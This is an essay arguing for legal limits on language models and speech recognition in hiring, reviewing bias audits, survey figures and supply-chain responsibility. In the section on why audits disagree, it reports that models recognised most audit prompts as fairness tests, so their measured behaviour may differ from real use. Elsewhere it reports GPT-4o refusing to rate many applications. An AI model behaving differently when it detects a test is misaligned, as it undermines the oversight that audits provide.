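# Regulating language technology in hiring and employment: the case for restricting its use

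## How employers use language technology to choose staff

Language technology is software that processes written or spoken language. The research field behind it is called natural language processing, or NLP. Employers use the software to extract facts from résumés, compare applicants with a job advert, rank them, transcribe interviews and score the answers. Some also use it to estimate an applicant's personality from how they talk. Much of this happens during screening, when an employer sorts, scores or rejects applicants before an interview.

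Employers use such software largely because they receive so many applications. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, took evidence from more than 30 employers for a 2026 report. The ICO's *Key findings* cites a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Employers told the regulator that automation shortened hiring and brought more engaged applicants to the final stages, though some had dropped the tools because they no longer needed them. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that applicants now use AI to tailor résumés and cover letters to each advert, so employers' software often scores text that AI helped to write.

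Researchers have found that some of these systems' errors affect certain groups of applicants more than others. Companies can fix part of this problem by changing the software. People disagree about how the law should address the rest, and legislators in the European Union, New York City and Colorado have already taken different approaches.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies online for a job as a payroll clerk at a large company. The steps below follow the pipeline that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, with opening questions and an interview added. Employers differ in which of these steps they use and in what order.

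The application form opens with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds the required certificate. Employers call these "kill questions" because a wrong answer ends the application. The employer chooses the questions. The ICO does not count the result as an automated decision because, in its view, the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the person.

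A parser then splits her résumé, perhaps a PDF, into fields for past employers, dates, qualifications and skills. This is difficult because people lay out résumés in many different ways. If the parser drops the end date of one job, the record may show a gap in employment, and every later step works from that record. The parser comes from the vendor (the company that builds or sells the hiring system) or from another firm that supplies the vendor.

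The software then converts the parsed résumé and the job advert into a form it can compare, generally lists of numbers. The employer writes the advert, which strongly affects what counts as a match, and the vendor chooses the method of comparison. The comparison produces a score, such as 71 out of 100. Once every applicant has a score, the software can rank them, and the payroll applicant comes 340th out of 2,000.

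Whether an applicant's score ends her application depends on the cut-off, which the employer normally sets within the options the vendor's software offers. A company might go no further with anyone who scores below 75, or its recruiters might open only the first 200 files. The same score can therefore lead to an interview at one company and a rejection at another, and a vendor that tests only its scoring formula will not know which.

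An applicant who clears the threshold, say 70, then records answers on video or talks to software that asks the questions aloud. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and a second program scores the transcript for the competencies the job needs. Some tools also predict a personality type from the applicant's language, tone and what they said. The ICO found tools of both kinds, but no employer that used biometric data to detect emotions. The trade publication HR Dive describes a survey of nearly 1,400 workers in which 34% of companies used AI for interviews, and half of those let it conduct the interview. The vendor controls the speech recogniser and the scoring model, and the employer decides how much the result counts.

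At the end, a recruiter opens a shortlist with names, scores and perhaps a report on each interview. Applicants who score below a threshold may never appear on it. *Better Together* (2025), an experimental study of AI interviews, describes a common division of labour. Generalist recruiters use the application materials and a keyword-based résumé score to choose whom to put forward, with no fixed rule for weighing the two. A hiring manager, often from the team with the vacancy, then interviews those applicants and passes or fails them. In that process, the AI interview came before the recruiter's review, so the recruiter could have its report when choosing.

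### Vendors and employers

The EU's AI Act calls the vendor a "provider" and the employer a "deployer", and Colorado's law calls the vendor a "developer". Often more than two companies are involved. A vendor may build its product on a third company's general language model, and Punzi and colleagues describe how less information then reaches each successive party. The model's maker only has to give the vendor a high-level description and keeps the fuller technical documentation for regulators. The vendor passes instructions for use to the employer, who must then explain the outcome to an applicant.

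Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, count over 250 commercial AI tools for human resources and argue that nobody in the supply chain behind such tools can see all of it. Employers are legally responsible for software they cannot inspect, and vendors see little of how their products behave once customers have configured them. A résumé parser that shows no bias when tested alone may still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking formula and cut-off.

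When an employer uses a vendor's hiring software, each company can easily blame the other. The British regulator audited vendors between August 2023 and May 2024, and the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) records that some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the employers who used their tools, usually under vague contracts. Others did better and gave each customer a separate model that used less personal information. The American vendor Workday, which faces a discrimination suit over its screening software, says that its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That may well be right in a narrow sense, since the customer chooses whom to hire, but it leaves open how much the software's score influenced the choice.

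### From keywords to language models

The oldest matching systems count shared words. A standard method, TF–IDF, weights each word by the number of times it appears in a document, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. This gives "payroll" a high weight and "the" almost none. A recruiter can check which words produced a score, but an applicant who wrote "wages administration" gets no credit for "payroll".

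Embedding systems can match a résumé to a job advert even when the two use different words. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text. Training places texts with similar meanings near each other, so "wages administration" is close to "payroll". The software usually compares a résumé vector *a* with an advert vector *b* by cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The individual numbers have no plain meaning, so nobody can tell from them why a résumé received its score.

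A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict words. A vendor can give one the job advert and a résumé and ask for a rating from 1 to 10. Punzi and colleagues point out that a single prompt can replace the parsing, matching and scoring steps, with no training on hiring data. The model can also write a justification for its rating, but this is more generated text, not a record of how the rating was calculated. A vendor that rents a closed model has to test it from outside, for instance by deleting one line of a résumé and checking whether the score changes. If the model's maker updates it, scores can shift even though the vendor and the employer have changed nothing.

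Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, find that working systems still use keyword search and hard filters, with language models added. Some products are now recruiting agents, which search for candidates, track each case and choose their next step as results come in. None of the 40 representative works that Zhao and Wei examined in detail established that a system could safely make the final employment decision.

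They also object to the phrase "AI match score", because it covers several judgements. One system estimates whether an applicant meets the stated requirements. Another predicts whether the applicant would reply to a message, or whether a recruiter would click on the profile. An employer who sees a score of 71 may not know which of these it measures.

### How many employers use these tools

Published estimates of the share of employers using AI in hiring range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The low figure comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM, the American association of HR professionals. In its December 2025 survey, 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Use in HR was more common in large organisations, at 60% of those with at least 5,000 staff against 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM does not sell screening software, but its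 figures are rough because it did not weight the answers to match the wider economy, and its report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

Many of the high figures come from companies with a product to promote. Resume Genius, which sells a résumé builder, surveyed 1,500 American hiring managers and team members and reported that 87% used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen résumés. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers an earlier survey by the same firm, which put overall use at nearly 80%. The figure in O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (2026) comes from a survey of 1,000 managers by MyPerfectResume, another résumé builder. Hirevue, which sells interview software, reports in its *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily and only 41%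 trust it. A Reuters story carried by Claims Journal cites "numerous surveys" that put use above 80% of US employers, but names none of them. British employers seem to be slower to adopt AI. Workplace Journal's *UK lagging behind in AI recruitment, YouGov finds* (2026) covers a poll for the background-screening firm HireRight, in which 42% of UK HR leaders said they used no AI in HR.

Part of the spread comes from what each survey counts. Using AI in recruitment can mean having a chatbot draft a job advert or having software reject 9,000 applicants. The results also depend on whether a survey counts firms or the people who work in them. The US Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in any business function, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment. HR was not among the three most common functions. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports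 an 18% estimate from the same Census survey alongside an employment-weighted 78% from an Atlanta Fed survey, so weighting alone does not explain the gap.

How often software rejects people by itself matters more for regulation, but the survey answers differ so widely that they are close to useless. In the earlier Resume Genius survey, 19% of managers said AI screened out some applicants under rules that humans had set, and 6% said it could advance or reject people with limited human review. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that in what appears to be the MyPerfectResume survey, 65% said AI rejected applicants before any human looked at them. Employers may not know how often their software decides alone. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated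 decisions at some point, and the regulator warns that some may wrongly believe their tools only support a human decision.

A minority of employers probably use AI in hiring, and its use seems to be much more common among the largest. Because those employers hire so many people, applicants will encounter these systems more often than the share of employers using them suggests.

### Disparate impact, proxies and validity

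A rule has a disparate impact when it appears neutral but produces unequal results for protected groups, whether or not anyone intended them. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

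Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. Sharma and Molamohammadi trace it to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which require an employer with such a result to show that its procedure is related to the job. They add that current rules don't make clear which stage of hiring the ratio should describe. This can change the result, because two successive stages with a ratio of 0.85 each would both pass, but their combined ratio of about 0.72 would not.

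Software can produce unequal results even when it never receives anyone's race, sex or disability, because other features can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for these protected traits. Dialect can be a proxy for race, and the plaintiffs in the Workday case allege that gaps in employment history are a proxy for disability and illness. The ICO also found vendors that guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. Some did so to monitor bias, but the ICO judged the guesses too inaccurate for that purpose.

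Validity is the degree to which a score measures or predicts what it is said to, such as job performance. It is separate from the impact ratio. A lottery would give every group the same chance but have no validity, and a test that predicts performance well may still produce an impact ratio below 0.8. Validity is hard to establish from the data that vendors tend to have. Zhao and Wei note that records of clicks and applications mix up who was qualified with who was interested and whose profile appeared on the screen. A system can therefore reproduce those records accurately without predicting good work. Few employers seem able to notice this, given that 56% of the HR professionals in the SHRM survey said their organisations did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

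### Technical corrections and use restrictions

A technical correction changes a system's data, model, prompt or output to remove a fault, but does not limit where the employer can use the system. Examples include deleting names from résumés before scoring and retraining a speech recogniser on more accents. A use restriction is a rule that forbids a use of a system or allows it only on certain conditions. The two can work together, as when a law requires a test and the vendor fixes any faults the test reveals. If no fix works, a restriction can still prevent employers from using the system on applicants.

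Legislators can choose from six main kinds of measure. A ban forbids a particular use, such as scoring an applicant's emotions. An approval requirement makes the vendor or employer show that a system meets set standards before anyone sells or uses it. A bias audit, often done by an outside auditor, tests whether a system's results differ between groups. Notice rules require employers to tell applicants about the software, and sometimes to give reasons for a rejection or offer another way to apply. A human-decision rule requires the system's output to be reviewed by a person with the information and authority to change it. Liability lets rejected applicants or public authorities take the employer, the vendor or both to court when a system discriminates.

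## How language models and speech recognition treat different groups of applicants

The argument for restricting hiring software depends partly on whether it treats some groups of applicants worse than others. The name on a résumé has little effect on how current language models rate it, and any gap researchers find often favours women or minority applicants. But recent models still rate people lower when they write in African American English, and speech recognisers make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. Most of this evidence comes from experiments on general-purpose models outside any employer's system, so it is a better guide to the kinds of error these systems make than to how many people have lost a job because of them.

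### Dialect

Most later work on dialect builds on an experiment in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics, in which people hear speech in two dialects and judge the speaker each time. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with translations into Standardized American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to various next words. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference in the model's predictions for paired texts came from the dialect. A second run with unpaired tweets gave similar results.

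The experiment covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that the models associated most strongly with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead produced words like "brilliant" and "passionate". Hofmann and colleagues call bias triggered by dialect alone "covert" and bias that appears when a prompt names the group "overt".

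To study employment, the researchers replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. Each occupation got a score, negative if the models linked it more to Standardized American English and positive if they linked it more to African American English. The average was −0.046, a statistically significant result, so the models were slightly less likely to link speakers of African American English with any job. The occupations they linked least with the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, and those they linked most included cook, soldier and guard. Across the 65 occupations in the prestige analysis, the scores accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige, and jobs linked more to African American English tended to have lower prestige.

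Two common ways of improving a model did not help with covert stereotypes, which appear when only dialect indicates a speaker's race. Larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but showed stronger covert stereotypes. The second method was training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like those they prefer. GPT-3.5 had this training, but its predecessor GPT-3 did not. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with them rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When only dialect indicated the group, the average moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be chance.

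The researchers acknowledge that they made up the details of these tasks. No sensible employer would ask a model to guess someone's occupation from one tweet, and the newest model in the experiment dates from 2023. The study alone would be weak grounds for regulating the tools employers buy today.

Törnberg (2026) repeated the comparison on much newer systems in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. Between January and March 2026, 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about short texts in both dialects. One question, tested on 15 self-introductions, was whether the writer was hireable. The share of "yes" answers was on average 31 percentage points lower for African American English. All 19 models showed a gap in this direction, and it was statistically significant for 14 of them. The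 average gap for professional tone was 77 points.

These effects are very large, but they come from only 15 texts. Törnberg also made the dialect versions by adding features from a list, such as "ain't" and dropped forms of "to be", so the texts may contain more of these features than a real applicant's cover letter would. This matters because Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts where such features were more frequent. Many applicants use AI to polish their written applications, so dialect probably reaches the software more often through transcripts of spoken interviews.

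Ranking applicants against each other may make the problem worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first with each tweet alone and then with both versions together. They measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, here the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A value of 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. Even when rating tweets alone, all three models rated the standard version as more articulate, with a *d* of about 0.6 to 0.7. When DeepSeek-V3 saw the two versions together, its *d* values rose by 52% on average. Some other versions of the Llama model showed smaller side-by-side effects, so the increase is common but not universal.

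The penalty extends beyond American dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and institutions, did better than Standard American English when the prompt concerned a formal tenant assessment. A dialect's prestige therefore seems to matter as well as its association with race. However, the study examined housing rather than hiring, and a model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which two native speakers then checked.

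Evidence from interviews is closer to hiring but harder to interpret. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 job seekers in the UK and Ireland and 100 in India, removed names and places from the transcripts, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score them. The Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures, including hireability. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Some of it may reflect work experience, since all the Indians were students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university, while half of the British and Irish group were 30 or older.

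### Names on résumés

For decades, social scientists have tested employers for discrimination by sending fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The same method works on software, and researchers can run tens of thousands of comparisons without taking up recruiters' time.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. Wilson and Caliskan put different names on the résumés, ranked the résumés by similarity to each job description, and checked which names made the top 10%. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did significantly better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test that compared them. These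 percentages are the share of tests with a significant preference and do not measure its size.

The results depended heavily on the choice of names. The White names in the main test were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to mirror the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding largely to how often a name appears in text. An applicant with a rare name loses out either way, but a bias against rare names would need a different fix from a preference for White people.

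For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained résumés and video interviews from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. Eight language models then rated the versions from 1 to 5. Most gave slightly higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. In the supplemental material to a later version, which covers 11 models, the resulting differences in hiring rates are a few percentage points and are largest at the strictest cut-offs. The published article, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), offers the hypothesis that developers' efforts to correct bias after the main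 training may have caused the gaps.

A larger audit found a similar pattern in most models released since 2024. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, favoured White names. It invited only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. The name made no difference in the other 94% of pairs. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

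The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models in that test favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model.

The most careful recent audit found almost no difference in how models treat different groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models had to rate applications, accept or reject them, or rank four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The models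 shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White names was about 0.2 points. The audit used only 12 hiring profiles, all synthetic, and the researchers warn against treating the result as proof that the models are fair. Still, the result makes it unlikely that names have a large effect on the decisions of the best current models.

### Why the audits disagree

Differences between models do not fully explain why the studies disagree. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured White and male names, whereas Gaebler and colleagues found that it gave higher ratings to women and minorities. The two teams may have used different versions, and they certainly used different applications and questions. One asked for a yes or no based on a short profile, while the other asked for a written summary and several ratings based on a full application.

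The type of job can matter as well. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews the research and finds that higher scores for women are widespread. It also cites Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that adverts in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT carried this gendered framing into its assessments of candidates. Results for caste in India conflict too. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a study in which models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, but Rao and colleagues found no significant effect when they changed the names in their Indian transcripts. Averages can also hide how models treat smaller groups. The same review describes a large experiment in which women's names scored higher but Black men's names scored lower.

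How an auditor presents applications may affect the result as much as the names do. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any group gained or lost. When the models compared four applications that were identical except for the names, the result was always a tie. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties reveal little about race. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A simple audit may therefore measure how a model behaves in a test it can identify. Vohra and Ravikiran then mixed names with applications of different quality, and the models mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of their free answers. Even with this design, the researchers detected no penalty in hiring.

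The choice of cut-off can change which group passes more often. When Gaebler and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the original applications and counted only a rating of 5 as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups were nearly equal. Almost all of the 11 models in the supplement could violate the four-fifths rule at some cut-off. These figures compare different people, so they may partly reflect real differences in qualifications, and the estimates are imprecise. But an employer that changes its cut-off after an audit may no longer be using the system that the auditor tested.

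The most important difference is between names and dialect, which Törnberg tested on the same 19 models. Black names raised the share of "hireable" answers by about 3 percentage points, while African American English lowered it by 31. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to see, since anyone can swap Emily for Lakisha and compare the scores, and have left the rest largely uncorrected. The name tests also hinted at remaining bias, because the models were 6 points less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined, even though they rated them more hireable. A hiring tool that scores qualities separately could reproduce the lower self-discipline ratings without the higher hireability ratings.

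If Törnberg is right, an audit that only changes names could pass a system that marks applicants down for speaking the way many Black applicants do. Törnberg's explanation is unproven because nobody outside the companies can see what their training corrected, but the gap between the two results exists whether or not the explanation is right.

### Speech recognition

An automated interview usually begins with a transcript, and errors made at this stage, before a language model processes the answers, can lower an applicant's score. The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If an applicant says "I did not miss a single deadline" and the recogniser drops "not", the rate is one in seven, or 14%, and the answer now means the opposite.

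Researchers have found for years that speech recognition systems make more errors for Black Americans. An early and influential study by Koenecke and colleagues, summarised in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), found this in commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four companies' systems on recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people.

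| Recogniser | White | African American | Chicano | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

At the average error rates, the transcript of a 300-word answer would contain about 45 errors for a White speaker and 60 for a Black speaker. The choice of speech recogniser, which the vendor normally makes, affects accuracy even more than the speaker's group does. Amazon's recogniser made fewer errors with African American speakers than Google's made with White speakers. IBM's performed similarly for those two groups but got more than a third of words wrong for Chicano speakers.

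Race is only one of the factors that affect the accuracy of speech recognition. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reviews studies that found accuracy also varied by age, gender, region and first language. It was lower for people whose speech is affected by conditions such as Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and dysarthria, a weakness of the muscles used in speaking. This raises a separate legal issue, since employers often have a duty to adapt their hiring process for disabled applicants.

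In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other groups filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor Hirevue on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning during a recorded interview, denied her the promotion, and sent feedback advising her to practise active listening. The groups argue that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for people who do not speak standard English. Both companies deny the allegations. Hirevue says that Intuit did not use its AI scoring for this interview, though the applicant had no way of knowing whether it had.

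It is less clear how much transcription errors lower an applicant's score. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), viewers rated speakers lower when the subtitles contained errors. The penalty was the same for standard and non-standard accents, so a group whose speech produces more errors would receive lower ratings even if nobody disliked its accent. But those raters were people watching a video, and a language model may be better at guessing what a garbled sentence meant. Errors could also have affected Rao and colleagues' comparison of British and Indian interviews, because they used a speech recogniser to transcribe both sets.

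### When many employers use the same model

An applicant rejected by a recruiter with odd tastes can apply to other companies, but this may not help if those companies use the same software. Suppose ten employers each reject 42% of applicants, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.42 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 6,000. If all ten instead use one model with the same cut-off and give it the same information, it makes the same decision each time, so 42% of applicants are rejected by every employer.

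*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the vendor pymetrics covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's models scored applicants on how they played a set of online games and, on average, did not recommend 42% of them. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, which is more than chance would produce. Some companies shared a model. Even where the models differed, pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application it screened for that person during that time.

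Some of that 4% may have been unsuited to all ten jobs. Bommasani and colleagues tested this by running every applicant through every model, and found that each would have received at least one recommendation. But an applicant would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. For a comparison with human decisions, the researchers used a field experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. The rejection patterns closely matched what they would expect if employers had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because invented applicants probably vary less than real ones.

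The same records show how an average can hide unequal treatment. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

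Pymetrics assesses applicants with games, and nobody has published comparable records for systems that use a language model to score résumés or interviews. Employers' adverts and prompts differ, so these systems' results may vary more between employers than those of pymetrics. But all 19 models in Törnberg's test marked down African American English. If that carries over to real interviews, an applicant who speaks it could face the same disadvantage from vendors that share no code.

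### Human recruiters and the benefits of automation

Human recruiters discriminate too, so these findings don't show that applicants would do better without the software. Gao and colleagues cite two American field experiments as their baseline. In the first, published by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, résumés with White names received 50% more replies than identical ones with Black names. The second, the experiment with 83,000 applications by Kline, Rose and Walters, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names within the same employer. Most current language models show a smaller gap on the same kind of test or favour Black names.

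The percentages are not strictly comparable. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap was about 3.2 points, but employers replied to around 6.5% of the applications with Black names, so those applicants lost a third of the replies they might have had. A gap of 3 points matters much less when a model accepts more than half of all applicants, as in Vohra and Ravikiran's test. A favourable average for Black or female applicants also does not offset discrimination against someone else. In the United States and many other countries, a White man who loses a job because of his race or sex also has a legal claim.

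There is less evidence comparing models with people on dialect and accent. People hold these prejudices, and language models probably learned them from human writing. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compared how native speakers and six models rated the same texts. Both groups rated non-native writing lower, especially for fluency, though the models' penalty was somewhat smaller. Törnberg had no human raters, so the 31-point gap could be smaller or larger than a recruiter's. A model can apply its penalty to far more people than any one recruiter sees, and recruiters who receive its scores may adopt the same bias.

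Automation can also improve hiring, and the best evidence comes from interviews. *Better Together*, the study of AI interviews in technical hiring, compared finalists chosen with the help of an AI interview report with finalists chosen from résumés. In two experiments, the pass rate in the final human interview was about 20 percentage points higher for finalists chosen with the report. The researchers think the reports help most with early-career technical jobs, where résumés contain little useful information. Applicants without a famous university or employer to list might benefit from the chance to show what they know.

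*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a much larger field experiment, supports the same conclusion. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI. People evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision, so the benefit came from using software to ask the questions. The experiment offers much weaker support for software that scores answers or rejects applicants by itself.

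## What technical corrections can and cannot fix

A vendor whose software treats some applicants worse than others can often reduce the problem and keep selling the software. Corrections range from deleting names to changing the numbers inside a language model. They work best when the fault has one known source, such as a name, and much less well when the same information appears throughout the résumé. No correction can determine which kind of equality a hiring system should aim for, or make a score useful if it is unrelated to the job.

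### Deleting names and other clues

About ten years ago, Amazon tried deleting clues to applicants' gender, but this did not save its recruiting project. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on five anonymous sources, who described a team in Edinburgh that had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

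Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally. But the models also favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured", and nobody could guarantee that they would not pick up other proxies. They also often recommended unqualified people. The results were close to random, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

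Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much a résumé reveals about gender after this kind of editing. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's gender. Because men and women often have different jobs, the researchers paired each man's résumé with a woman's that showed similar experience, education and skills, then trained classifiers to tell the two apart. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a random woman's résumé. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

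A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.85 on the full résumés. Deleting names, email addresses and links lowered this to 0.78, and deleting words such as "waitress" and "salesman" lowered it to 0.75. Deleting hobbies made almost no further difference. A language model, which can also pick up on context and writing style, scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. Better software can therefore undo much of what deletion achieves.

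Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the words that revealed most about gender, thousands at a time. After 40,000 deletions, the language model scored 0.54 at predicting gender, close to guessing. But a second model, which predicted who would get a callback, started to perform worse once the gender score fell below about 0.70. Some of that lost accuracy may not matter much, because callbacks are recruiters' past decisions and may contain their biases. However, the researchers did not retrain the gender classifier after each round, and a new one might have detected clues that the old one missed.

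Current language models recover these traits even more easily when the clues are strong. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They added to each résumé languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. All 18 models they tested identified both ethnicity and gender with F1 scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The models inferred ethnicity from the languages and gender from the other details. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men generally did best, and those typical of Malay and Indian women did worst. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged six or seven percentage points.

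The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés would usually be harder to classify. *PopResume* (2026) also argues that adding such details by hand breaks their natural connection with the rest of the résumé, so tests of this kind cannot show how disparities arise among real applicants. In a small check by Tan and colleagues, human readers could also identify nearly everyone, which suggests that employers who hide names from recruiters have the same problem.

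Deleting names still helps when the name itself causes the gap. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, five models rated 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, and women's names raised the score by about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Replacing each name with a placeholder removed nearly all of this advantage, which was inevitable because the male and female versions differed only in the name. The result shows what caused the gap in that test, but men's and women's real résumés differ in other ways too. The placeholder also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to rate 42% of the edited applications, so an employer that adds a name filter needs to test it together with the model.

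### Debiasing word representations

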